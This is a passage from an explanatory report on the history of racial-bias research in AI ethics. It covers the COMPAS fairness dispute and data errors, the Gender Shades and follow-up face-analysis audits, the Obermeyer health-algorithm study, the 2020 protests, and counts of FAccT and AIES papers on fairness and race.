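ProPublica reported on these papers under the headline that the Wisconsin defenders also used, and wrote that the bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". That phrase overstates the designers' control. The conflict comes from unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, and designers can only choose which measure will be unequal. Nor is the result fair just because the conflict is inevitable. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to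 recommend one definition over another.

### How the dispute became a research programme

Kleinberg and colleagues released their paper in September 2016, four months after *Machine Bias*. In October, Sam Corbett-Davies and other researchers explained the dispute in The Washington Post (2016), writing that it depended on a "subtle ethical question" and noting that Wisconsin's supreme court had cited the controversy in the Loomis case. This was well before either conference met, so FAT* and AIES cannot have put COMPAS on the public agenda. A newsroom's reporting influenced researchers who would soon need somewhere to publish, including Chouldechova, who presented the child-welfare study at FAT* 2018.

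COMPAS presented researchers with two reasonable definitions of fairness and a proof that a score could rarely satisfy both. Research on racial discrimination by software before 2016, such as Sweeney's study of adverts, had not given them a puzzle like this. Mathematicians and computer scientists could now publish papers that proposed a third definition, found the best compromise between the first two, or calculated how much a compromise would reduce accuracy, all without taking a position on American prisons.

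ProPublica also saved researchers tedious work by joining records from several agencies and putting the result online. Downey uses the main file to teach students in *Predicting Crime*. It has 7,214 rows and 53 columns, including race, age, sex and the COMPAS scores. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, called the ProPublica data "perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field".

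Many of the papers that use this file train a new model instead of auditing COMPAS. They train it to predict the arrests in the file, measure the gap between Black and white defendants, apply a method to reduce it, and report how much accuracy they lose. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020) is typical in treating recorded reoffending as the "ground truth", the correct answer used to judge a model. Without a fairness constraint, its system learned a rule that combined earlier offences with being African American.

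Race is essential to the story of COMPAS, but the mathematics applies to any two groups with different base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues call them groups 1 and 2, and apply the same reasoning to men and women who see online adverts. A researcher could therefore report racial disparities in a results table and say very little about race. This kind of mathematical work was prominent at FAccT, where *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found an outsized focus on quantitative studies of fairness.

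In 2021 Bao, Zhou and colleagues argued in *It's COMPASlicated* that conference publishing had helped to entrench the dataset. One of them, Desmarais, had told ProPublica five years earlier how little evidence there was. They wrote that authors often have less than a week to answer reviewers, so a request for another experiment favours any free dataset that records people's race. Once an admired paper has used COMPAS, they added, later authors need it to compare their results, and leaving it out risks rejection. They based this account on experience and did not test it, but it fits the short deadlines and the reliance on insiders as reviewers described in the first section.

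### Errors in the data

Researchers used ProPublica's main file for three years, apparently without noticing a mistake in it. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they got their scores by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept those who had one. Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently, counted 998 people wrongly kept in the file. Without them, the share of defendants with a new arrest falls from 45% to 36%. Northpointe used the same data in its reply and also missed the problem.

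The mistake did not change ProPublica's main finding. False positive rates depend only on people with no new arrest, and the file had the right number of those. False negative rates barely changed, because the 998 extra people had scores much like those of other reoffenders. Northpointe's figures changed more. After the correction, 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants marked as higher risk had a new arrest. This widened the gap from four percentage points to about six, which made predictive parity a slightly weaker defence of the score.

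Using arrests to measure crime is a more serious problem, because deleting rows can't fix it. Chouldechova pointed to FBI figures showing that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the measured base rates for the two groups will be wrong by different amounts.

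If both groups reoffended at the same rate of 60%, but police arrested 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the records would show base rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in ProPublica's file. These arrest rates are hypothetical and are not evidence about Broward's police. The true gap could be smaller or larger than the recorded one. Researchers cannot tell which from the file, and both the dispute over COMPAS and the theorems that explain it depend on the gap in base rates.

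Arrests also affect a model's inputs. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a law professor and former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". Three earlier arrests were therefore much weaker evidence of risk for a Black man than for a white man. A model that treats the two records alike will overestimate the Black man's risk. The race labels have problems too, since the file treats "Hispanic" as a race, whereas official American statistics treat it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have.

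Some of the unfairness that researchers set out to correct may also be noise. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that when individual models were trained on COMPAS data, their error rates for each group varied widely by chance. Combining the predictions of many models shrank the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. This result applies to new models trained on the data, not to the 21-point gap that ProPublica found in the COMPAS scores themselves. But it suggests that a method tested on only a few models could be correcting unfairness that averaging more models would have removed.

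### Missing context, and the case for using COMPAS anyway

Even a perfect dataset would not show what happens to defendants, because judges can ignore a score. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges are more likely to depart from a tool's recommendation when the defendant is Black, though it is unclear whether this widens or narrows the racial gap in jailing. Local officials also decide what counts as high risk. One study found that the label could mean anything from a 10% to a 42% chance of a new arrest, depending on the tool. For these reasons, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, whom Bao and colleagues quote, thought it more important to ask whether risk scores lead to greater disparities than the alternatives.

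Researchers who know little about courts can misread what the scores mean. While reviewing for leading machine-learning conferences, one member of Bao's team several times saw researchers treat a high-risk score as the good outcome for a defendant. In the data, "positive" means a predicted arrest, but the researchers had apparently assumed that it meant something desirable, as it would for a loan or a job.

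Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic test of fairness methods, and urged reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations instead. They did not object to studies of risk scores themselves, though they preferred that people who know criminal justice help with them. Such studies are valuable because much of what is known about the flaws in COMPAS data comes from people who used it. Other court data often takes months to obtain and comes with restrictions on sharing, so an outsider like Barenstein might never have been able to check it.

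The case for using COMPAS as a benchmark is mostly that it lets researchers compare methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but still uses the data, because it presents an improvement to a method that earlier researchers had tested on COMPAS and readers could then compare the results. It offers those results only as a technical comparison and warns that the data contain no reliable record of who reoffended. This is reasonable for a narrow claim about which of two methods closes a gap in a given table. But a flawed benchmark stays in use this way, since each new comparison gives the next author a reason to make another.

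*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, credits COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but questions its value as an all-purpose benchmark. Researchers still use it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025) used COMPAS as its real-world case study and introduced the data with the error rates that ProPublica published in 2016.

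## How did audits and the protests of 2020 make race a central subject?

Few people outside universities and courts followed the mathematical argument about COMPAS's error rates. Three audits from 2018 and 2019 were easier to explain because they found that commercial products worked worse for Black or darker-skinned people. FAT* and AIES each published one on face analysis, and the journal *Science* published one on health care. All three came out before a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020.

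### How Gender Shades tested faces

When Joy Buolamwini was a student, face-analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask, an experience she described to Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification, in which software labels a photo of a face as male or female. Face recognition is a different task, in which software identifies whose face it is.

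Existing collections of test photos had too few darker-skinned people to compare how well programs worked across skin colours. About 80% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, had lighter skin, as did 86% of those in Adience, a collection made for testing gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a program could get every one of them wrong and still score over 95%.

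Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set of photos from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose politicians because their identities are public and governments post their photos under permissive licences. They chose these six countries because many of their members of parliament are women and their populations are mostly at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Of the people in the set, 45% were women and 46% had darker skin.

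The labels came from the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type classification of skin that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people labelled the photos, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a label based on a photo can easily be off by one type.

*Gender Shades* labelled faces by skin type rather than race for several reasons. Americans who identify as Black have many different skin tones, so a test that included only the lighter-skinned among them could miss a problem. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin type was also directly relevant because default camera settings suit lighter skin. The Fitzpatrick scale used for the labels is itself biased, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. The photo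 set also included no members of parliaments in Asia or the Americas. Strictly speaking, the paper was a study of skin colour and sex, although many people have cited it as a study of race.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photos through services sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the share of each group that the software labelled with the wrong sex.

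| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's service misclassified the gender of about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women, where random guessing would get half of them right. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, so comparing only men would have shown no problem with skin colour. Researchers call a comparison of groups that combine traits, such as skin colour and gender, intersectional, and *Gender Shades* did much to make it a normal part of an audit.

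The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap. They looked only at the 437 South African politicians, whose portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, while no company's rate exceeded 2% for lighter-skinned women or men. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, so those low rates are rough. The test also doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that some face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, might have been rare in the companies' training photos.

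### Did naming the companies work?

Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed their results much as security researchers disclose a software flaw. In December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, and they published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after getting the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months.

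Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photos through the new versions on 21 August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, a paper that appeared at AIES. They also tested products from Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small company that had commented publicly on the first audit.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
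| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The companies named in 2018 improved most for the group they had served worst, and their overall accuracy rose too, so in this case there was no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the table can't show whether the named companies improved faster than the others. The best evidence that the audit mattered is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they released their new versions. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019), IBM also described "a very fruitful relationship" after the audit.

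The companies may have improved less on photos outside the test set. They did not have the set, but they could have rebuilt it from the information in the paper. IBM's replication gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17% in the retest, because IBM counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%.

Repairing the software created a new problem. To make its training photos more diverse, IBM assembled a database of a million faces from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the users' consent. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), including Buolamwini, warned that well-meant audits of face software could harm the people they were supposed to protect. A company that wants its software to work better on darker-skinned faces has a reason to collect more photos of them, and some of its customers may be police forces.

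### Amazon's objections

In a May 2018 letter posted by Human Rights Watch (2018), civil rights groups asked Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to stop supplying the company's face recognition product, Rekognition, to governments. *Actionable Auditing* later gave critics a number to cite against the product. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, replied within a day or so in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, calling the paper misleading. Buolamwini answered him in a post summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. In April 2019 about two dozen AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, sided with Buolamwini in an open letter, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition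 facial analysis*.

| Amazon's objection | Critics' reply |
|---|---|
| Gender classification and face recognition are separate technologies, so a test of one is no guide to the other. | They are closely related, and the same photos can train both. Police can also use gender to narrow a search. |
| The auditors did not state a confidence threshold, and police should use 99%. | Software can be confident and wrong, and users often keep the default settings. |
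| The auditors used a version that Amazon had since improved. | Some customers continue to use old versions. |
| Amazon tested 12,000 photos from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference. | Amazon did not describe the photos well enough for outsiders to judge the test. |

Amazon was right that this audit could not show how often a police search would pick the wrong person. In *Note to Press* (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same complaint about newspaper coverage. But the audit gave good reason to test the recognition software as well, and Amazon's defence relied on customers following its advice. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the website Gizmodo that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. The office later added that officers treated matches only as leads and made the final decisions themselves.

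### Tests of face recognition itself

In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested facial recognition directly. Its test covered 189 algorithms, a majority of the industry's, but did not include Amazon's. In his reply to the audit, Wood had explained that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's systems.

Face recognition can be one-to-one, as when a phone checks that a face belongs to its owner, or one-to-many, as when police search a database. A false positive is a match between two different people. In one-to-one tests, NIST found that false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates.

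The results also varied widely between companies. Many algorithms developed in China did not have higher error rates for East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable racial gap in false positives. This is consistent with the mathematics of the COMPAS dispute, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues makes an exception for perfect prediction. Face recognition can get close to perfect prediction because whether two photos show the same person has a definite answer, unlike whether a defendant will commit a crime next year.

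Facial recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, and the best algorithms now make few mistakes with good photos of any group, but results still depend on how police set up the system. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that London's Metropolitan Police uses on live video. It found no significant racial difference at strict settings, but more false alerts for Black people at looser ones. Wood's insistence on thresholds was therefore technically reasonable, though it does not help when a police force ignores the advice.

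An older system, used to search the UK's national police database, did much worse in test results that the same laboratory released in December 2025. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the combined figure again understated the problem for Black women. The Home Office had bought a replacement, which it planned to test early in 2026.

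### The health algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) in *Science* that October. Most auditors have to work from outside a system, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records. Sendhil Mullainathan, a member of the team, had also helped prove the theorem about risk scores.

American hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether they would benefit.

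The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. That is roughly true, but Americans spend less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The averages in the sample show the pattern:

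| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost per year | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Cost divided by illnesses | about $6,300 | about $4,400 |

The last row is a crude measure because some illnesses cost far more to treat than others. But it shows how Black patients could have higher average costs and still look healthier than they were.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm would have passed a calibration test like the one defenders of COMPAS used. It failed only when Obermeyer and colleagues used illness instead of cost as the outcome. Researchers working on COMPAS had a similar problem in using arrests to measure crime, but unlike the hospital, they had no better record to check against.

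To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer programme. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients in line from each group were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both percentages are shares of the patients who qualified. The share of Black patients who got help was much smaller, because so few patients of any race qualified.

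Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both illness and cost. That version reduced the bias, measured as the extra illnesses Black patients had at a given score, by 86% according to Chicago Booth and 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the paper did not name the manufacturer, so public naming can't explain the company's cooperation.

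The study soon became a standard example. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus opened a comment article in *Nature* with it in February 2020, and Stoyanovich and Wood later assigned both the study and the article to their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Like ProPublica's report on COMPAS, the study produced one of the field's best-known findings about race but came from outside the two conferences.

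### The summer of 2020

Floyd's death led to protests across the United States and in many other countries. On 8 June, two weeks after he died, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest step a big technology company had yet taken against discriminatory use of the technology. Krishna also wanted AI used by police to be tested for bias, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *IBM pledge to shelve facial-rec tech over bias concerns* (2020).

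Krishna's letter named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, three Black Americans killed that year, and linked the decision to racial justice. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reported that IBM would still support existing customers. Within days, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police until Congress passed a law on it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had argued in early 2019 that a ban on all government use would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect". Microsoft's pledge was consistent with this because it covered only police, but it went further than anything the company had offered before.

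Researchers spent part of that June arguing about where bias comes from. A team at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry photo of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches through realistic faces made by an image generator for one that would match the blurry photo if shrunk, so it cannot recover the original face. When someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

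Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photos, which were mostly of white people, and suggested that the same system trained in Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who was then at Google and left that December in a dispute over another paper, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased data. LeCun's explanation was plausible for PULSE, and the quick repairs after *Gender Shades* suggest that better data can help a lot. Gebru's objection applied to whether police should have such systems, which no set of training photos could settle. Even a perfectly accurate system could help them watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

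### FAccT's commitment

Soon after Floyd's death, the diversity council of the ACM, FAccT's parent body, issued a statement describing the society's volunteer leaders as "outraged" by the killings. FAccT's general chairs for 2021, Isaac, Elish and Richard Zemel, then published a letter titled "Commitment to Racial Equity + Justice". The letter is undated but mentions Rayshard Brooks, whom a police officer in Atlanta killed on 12 June.

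The chairs described racial discrimination and other mistreatment of marginalised groups as "one major focus of FAccT scholarship". They acknowledged failures at earlier conferences and promised new ways to take part and more diverse leaders and keynote speakers, with an emphasis on people of colour and on Black and Indigenous people. They set no numerical targets in the letter and did not propose changing how reviewers chose papers.

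The organisers of the 2021 conference, held online in March, kept several of these promises. The ACM (2021) announced three keynotes in its press release. Yeshimabeit Milner, the founder of Data for Black Lives, spoke on health, technology and race. Julia Angwin, who had led ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, spoke on journalism, and Katrina Ligett on flawed mathematical models. The organisers introduced panels for all attendees on subjects and regions that earlier programmes had neglected, including one on health inequalities during the pandemic. They cut fees for students and for people from poorer countries, and offered grants for internet access and care costs. Isaac listed systemic racism and discrimination among the year's most important themes.

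The commitment is harder to follow after that. Menus on the ACM FAccT website list a "DEI Scholars" programme (for diversity, equity and inclusion) for each year from 2022 to 2024, but not for 2025. The 2025 menu does include financial support, so the organisers may have renamed the programme instead of ending it.

### Audits or protests?

Companies fixed their products mostly because of the audits. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ changed their software in 2018, and the health algorithm's manufacturer was working on a fix by 2019, before the protests of 2020.

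Audits and campaigns had already made some progress against police use of face recognition by 2019, when San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology and Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption of it. But Amazon resisted its critics for more than 16 months after *Actionable Auditing*, then paused police use of its system 16 days after Floyd died. No new audit came out in those 16 days that could explain the change, so the protests are by far the best explanation of the timing.

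The protests explain less well why companies gave up face recognition in particular, when police buy many other kinds of software. By 2020 it was an obvious candidate, because researchers had measured its errors and civil rights groups had campaigned against it for two years. The protests might have led companies to the same decision without the audits, since campaigners also objected to surveillance by accurate systems. But companies would have found it harder to present the decision as a response to racial bias.

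Race was an established subject at the conferences well before Floyd's death. Gebru was on FAT*'s executive committee by 2019 (ACM FAccT, *ACM FAT\* 2019 Committees*). *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020), an attendee's account of the January 2020 meeting, describes a study of racial bias in police monitoring of social media in Oregon and a session on when researchers should refuse to build a system. The session's organisers cited the recent push to suspend face recognition.

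The protests clearly affected how FAccT's leaders described the conference and whom they invited to speak. The protests' effect on research is less certain. Organisers can choose new keynote speakers in a few months, but many of the papers at the March 2021 meeting were probably under way before Floyd died.

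## How much of the research is about race?

The claim that racial bias came to dominate AI ethics could mean at least four things: that most papers are about fairness, that many mention race, that many are mainly about race, or that researchers study race more than gender. Several teams have counted papers from the two conferences, and their headline figures range from 8% to 69%, mostly because they counted different things.

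Fairness was the largest subject at FAccT from 2018 to 2021, and counts suggest that about half of FAccT's papers from 2018 to 2020 mentioned race. But race was a main subject of roughly one in ten papers, or fewer, at FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2025. Reviews that give figures for both race and gender show more work on gender.

### Fairness

Laufer and colleagues sorted 224 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic, including 38 that were only extended abstracts. They started with the three topics in the conference's name and took subtopics from its calls for papers. After testing this scheme on a fifth of the papers, they added long-term impact as a fourth topic. They found that 69% of the papers dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency, 26% with accountability, 17% with long-term impact and 31% with other topics, such as privacy. The most common subtopic within fairness was discrimination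 against groups.

These percentages add up to 169% because a paper could have several topics. A paper that explains how a loan model works and also compares its errors for men and women would count under both transparency and fairness. The 69% is the share of papers that dealt with fairness at all, and the share mainly about fairness is probably lower. The group discrimination subtopic covers every kind of group, so it can't show how many papers were about race.

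Laufer and colleagues also tried topic modelling, in which software looks for words that tend to appear in the same papers, so nobody has to list the topics in advance. Fairness and machine learning again dominated. Four of the 22 topics were about fairness, and the team labelled them algorithm, optimisation, sensitive attributes and representation. None of the four labels refers to race alone, though "sensitive attributes" is the field's general term for characteristics such as race, sex and age.

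Narrower definitions give lower figures. In *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) started with 681 papers from both conferences between 2018 and 2022. They kept full papers that gave at least one formal definition of fairness and studied decisions made with a model, which left 139 papers, or 20%. Most legal, philosophical and interview-based work on fairness would not meet this test, so the figure is closer to the share of mathematical fairness research than of all fairness research.

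In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and AIES. They identified 4,226 papers on AI ethics and gave each a single main subject. Fairness and discrimination accounted for 42% of these papers, followed by privacy and surveillance with 23%. Two-thirds of the ethics papers came from general conferences on machine learning and language software, so the 42% is not directly comparable with the 69% for FAccT. Fairness was the most common subject in both counts, but it had a majority only in the FAccT count, where one paper could count under several topics.

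There is less evidence about AIES. Only 18% of its 2018 titles referred to fairness, bias or discrimination (see the second section), so fairness did not dominate the conference at the start.

The available figures for 2026 do not establish how much of the research is about race, even at FAccT, because the conference now sorts its papers differently. It asked authors to choose a primary focus area from six options, and fairness was not one of them.

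| Primary focus area, FAccT 2026 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

The table can't show whether attention to fairness or race has grown or shrunk since 2021, because a study of racial bias could belong to any of the six areas, depending on its method. Evaluations, for example, would probably include a test of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to Black users, but also a test of whether it gets its facts right.

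### Papers that mention race

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) studied how researchers define race in papers that discuss it. They started with everything FAccT published from 2018 to 2020 and kept papers whose abstracts contained "disparate" or any word built on "fair", "bias", "discriminat" or "parit". From these they kept the papers that used "race", "racial" or "racism", then checked by hand for other meanings of those words. That left 65 papers, including five extended abstracts.

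Turning 65 into a share requires the total number of FAccT papers in those years. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, reviewed both conferences from 2018 to 2021 and reported many results as both a number and a percentage. In 2018, for example, 9 FAccT papers made up 56% of the total, which implies 16 papers. The same calculation gives about 41 papers for 2019 and 69 for 2020, for a total of about 126 over the three years.

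By this estimate, 65 of the 126 FAccT papers from the first three years (52%) had a fairness term in the abstract and mentioned race. The estimate combines two studies that may not cover the same items. Laufer and colleagues counted 17 more FAccT papers for 2018 to 2021 than Birhane and colleagues did. If all 17 belong to the first three years, the share would be 45%.

A paper could enter this collection by using the word "race" once, so the share of papers that studied race in any depth must have been lower. But the collection will also lack some papers that mention race. The first step would exclude a study of police surveillance in Black neighbourhoods if its abstract contained none of the fairness terms.

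Some of the mentions of race come from standard datasets. Laufer and colleagues found that 75 of the 224 papers, about a third, used an off-the-shelf dataset. Of these, 14 used Adult Income, a set of American census records that includes race, 13 used COMPAS and 8 used German Credit. COMPAS appeared in 17.3% of those 75 papers, but in only about 6% of all 224.

In a more demanding test than a keyword search, Birhane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of 526 papers. They recorded how seriously each paper dealt with the unequal effects of AI systems and which groups it named as affected. Two people independently assessed 91% of the papers, and their judgements agreed closely. The papers named race and gender far more often than any other dimension, but 40% mentioned no effect on any group. The table shows the share of such papers at each conference.

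| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% | 50% |
| FAccT | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% | 25% |

AIES moved much closer to FAccT in these years. The largest drop came between its 2019 and 2020 meetings. The 2020 meeting was in February, before George Floyd's death, so the protests that followed can't explain the drop. The apparent rise at FAccT between 2018 and 2019 is less meaningful because the 2018 figure represents only two papers.

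The AIES data could exaggerate the fall. The percentages for 2018 imply 81 items, but AIES accepted only 61 papers that year, so Birhane and colleagues probably also counted student abstracts or invited talks. Even if none of the 20 extra items mentioned an effect on any group, the share of accepted papers that mentioned none would still be 61%, well above the 34% in 2021.

Birhane and colleagues saw these papers as a weakness of the field because they think AI ethics should pay attention to the people whom AI systems harm most. That is a reasonable view of what the field should do, but a paper may mention no group because its topic doesn't involve one, as with a philosophy paper on the moral status of machines. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that some papers did not fit their scheme, including one on how China's social credit system defines good and bad behaviour.

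Their figures also allow a rough upper limit on how many papers named any affected group:

| How the paper dealt with unequal effects | Share of all papers | Of these, named a group | Share of all papers that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned them in passing | 31% | 38% | 12% |
| Discussed them substantially | 17% | 76% | 13% |
| Made them the main focus | at most 12% | 89% | at most 11% |

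The last column adds up to about 35%, allowing for rounding. Some of those papers named only women or another non-racial group, so fewer than 35% named a racial group as affected. This is compatible with the estimate that half of FAccT's papers mentioned race, because Abdu and colleagues' search could match a column heading in a table of results, whereas Birhane and colleagues looked for a statement about who was affected. More than half of the papers they reviewed also came from AIES.

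### What papers do with COMPAS

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was among the works that papers at the two conferences cited most often, and Birhane and colleagues examined how researchers used it. They found that many papers mentioned the investigation or its data briefly before trying to make predictions of reoffending fairer. Most did not discuss what reoffending means when police and courts treat some people as likelier criminals from the start. Many also did not address where the data came from, or whether a better prediction tool would leave marginalised people worse off.

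Birhane and colleagues' main example is a 2021 FAccT paper by Taskesen and colleagues, which proposed a statistical test of whether a model is fair and tried it on COMPAS. The paper ends by warning that a "vicious" inspector could misuse such a test. Birhane and colleagues objected that the warning blames individual bad actors, when an ordinary official following ordinary rules can also do racial harm.

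Birhane and colleagues thought two other papers from 2021 did better. In one, Fogliato and colleagues investigated racial bias in the arrest records that tools like COMPAS rely on, and considered how police respond to crime in segregated areas. Birhane and colleagues thought they could still have said more about the history of anti-Black racism in Memphis, the city they studied. In the other, Krafft and colleagues worked with community organisers on a toolkit that helps people examine the AI systems their local governments use.

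It is debatable how much history a paper on a statistical test needs. A test can work even if its inventors never discuss policing, and readers may prefer to get that history from someone who knows it well. Birhane and colleagues also did not report how many papers fell short, so their reading illustrates a common habit but doesn't show how common it is. It does show why citing ProPublica is poor evidence that a paper is about race.

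### Papers about race

In the same review, at most 12% of the 526 papers from the early years were mainly about race. That figure covers all papers mainly about unequal effects, including those on gender and other groups. But the share of papers that either discussed unequal effects substantially or focused mainly on them rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

*Algorithmic Fairness over the Years* (Oloo and Lenders, 2025) presents part of a larger review that *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) sets out in full. Oloo and Lenders searched a general scientific database, a legal database and the proceedings of both conferences, and found 6,027 possible papers. After checking titles, and abstracts where necessary, they kept 1,570 on algorithmic fairness.

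Lenders and Oloo then recorded whether each paper focused on a particular demographic group. They counted a paper only if it examined discrimination against the group in its historical or cultural setting, which excluded papers that just used race or sex as a variable in an experiment. Between 2017 and 2019, only 2% to 6% of papers met this standard for any group. By 2023 around 10% did, with race and gender the most common categories.

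Papers focused on race were therefore a small part of fairness research even in 2023, and fairness is only one part of AI ethics. The strict rule and the decision to work from titles and abstracts both lower the figure. Lenders and Oloo also put papers on combinations of traits, such as race and gender, in a separate category, so a study of Black women could count there and not under race. They found two such papers in 2019, the first year any appeared, and 18 in 2022 and 2023 combined. They also left "bias in machine learning" out of their search because "bias" also has a purely mathematical meaning, so they may have missed some papers that never use words like "fair" or "discrimination".

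ProPublica's report visibly affected what researchers studied. Lenders and Oloo noticed a clear rise in papers on criminal risk assessment in the years after the report, and they did not count papers that only used COMPAS as a benchmark as being about criminal justice. But they found only 12 papers about policing in fifteen years of research.

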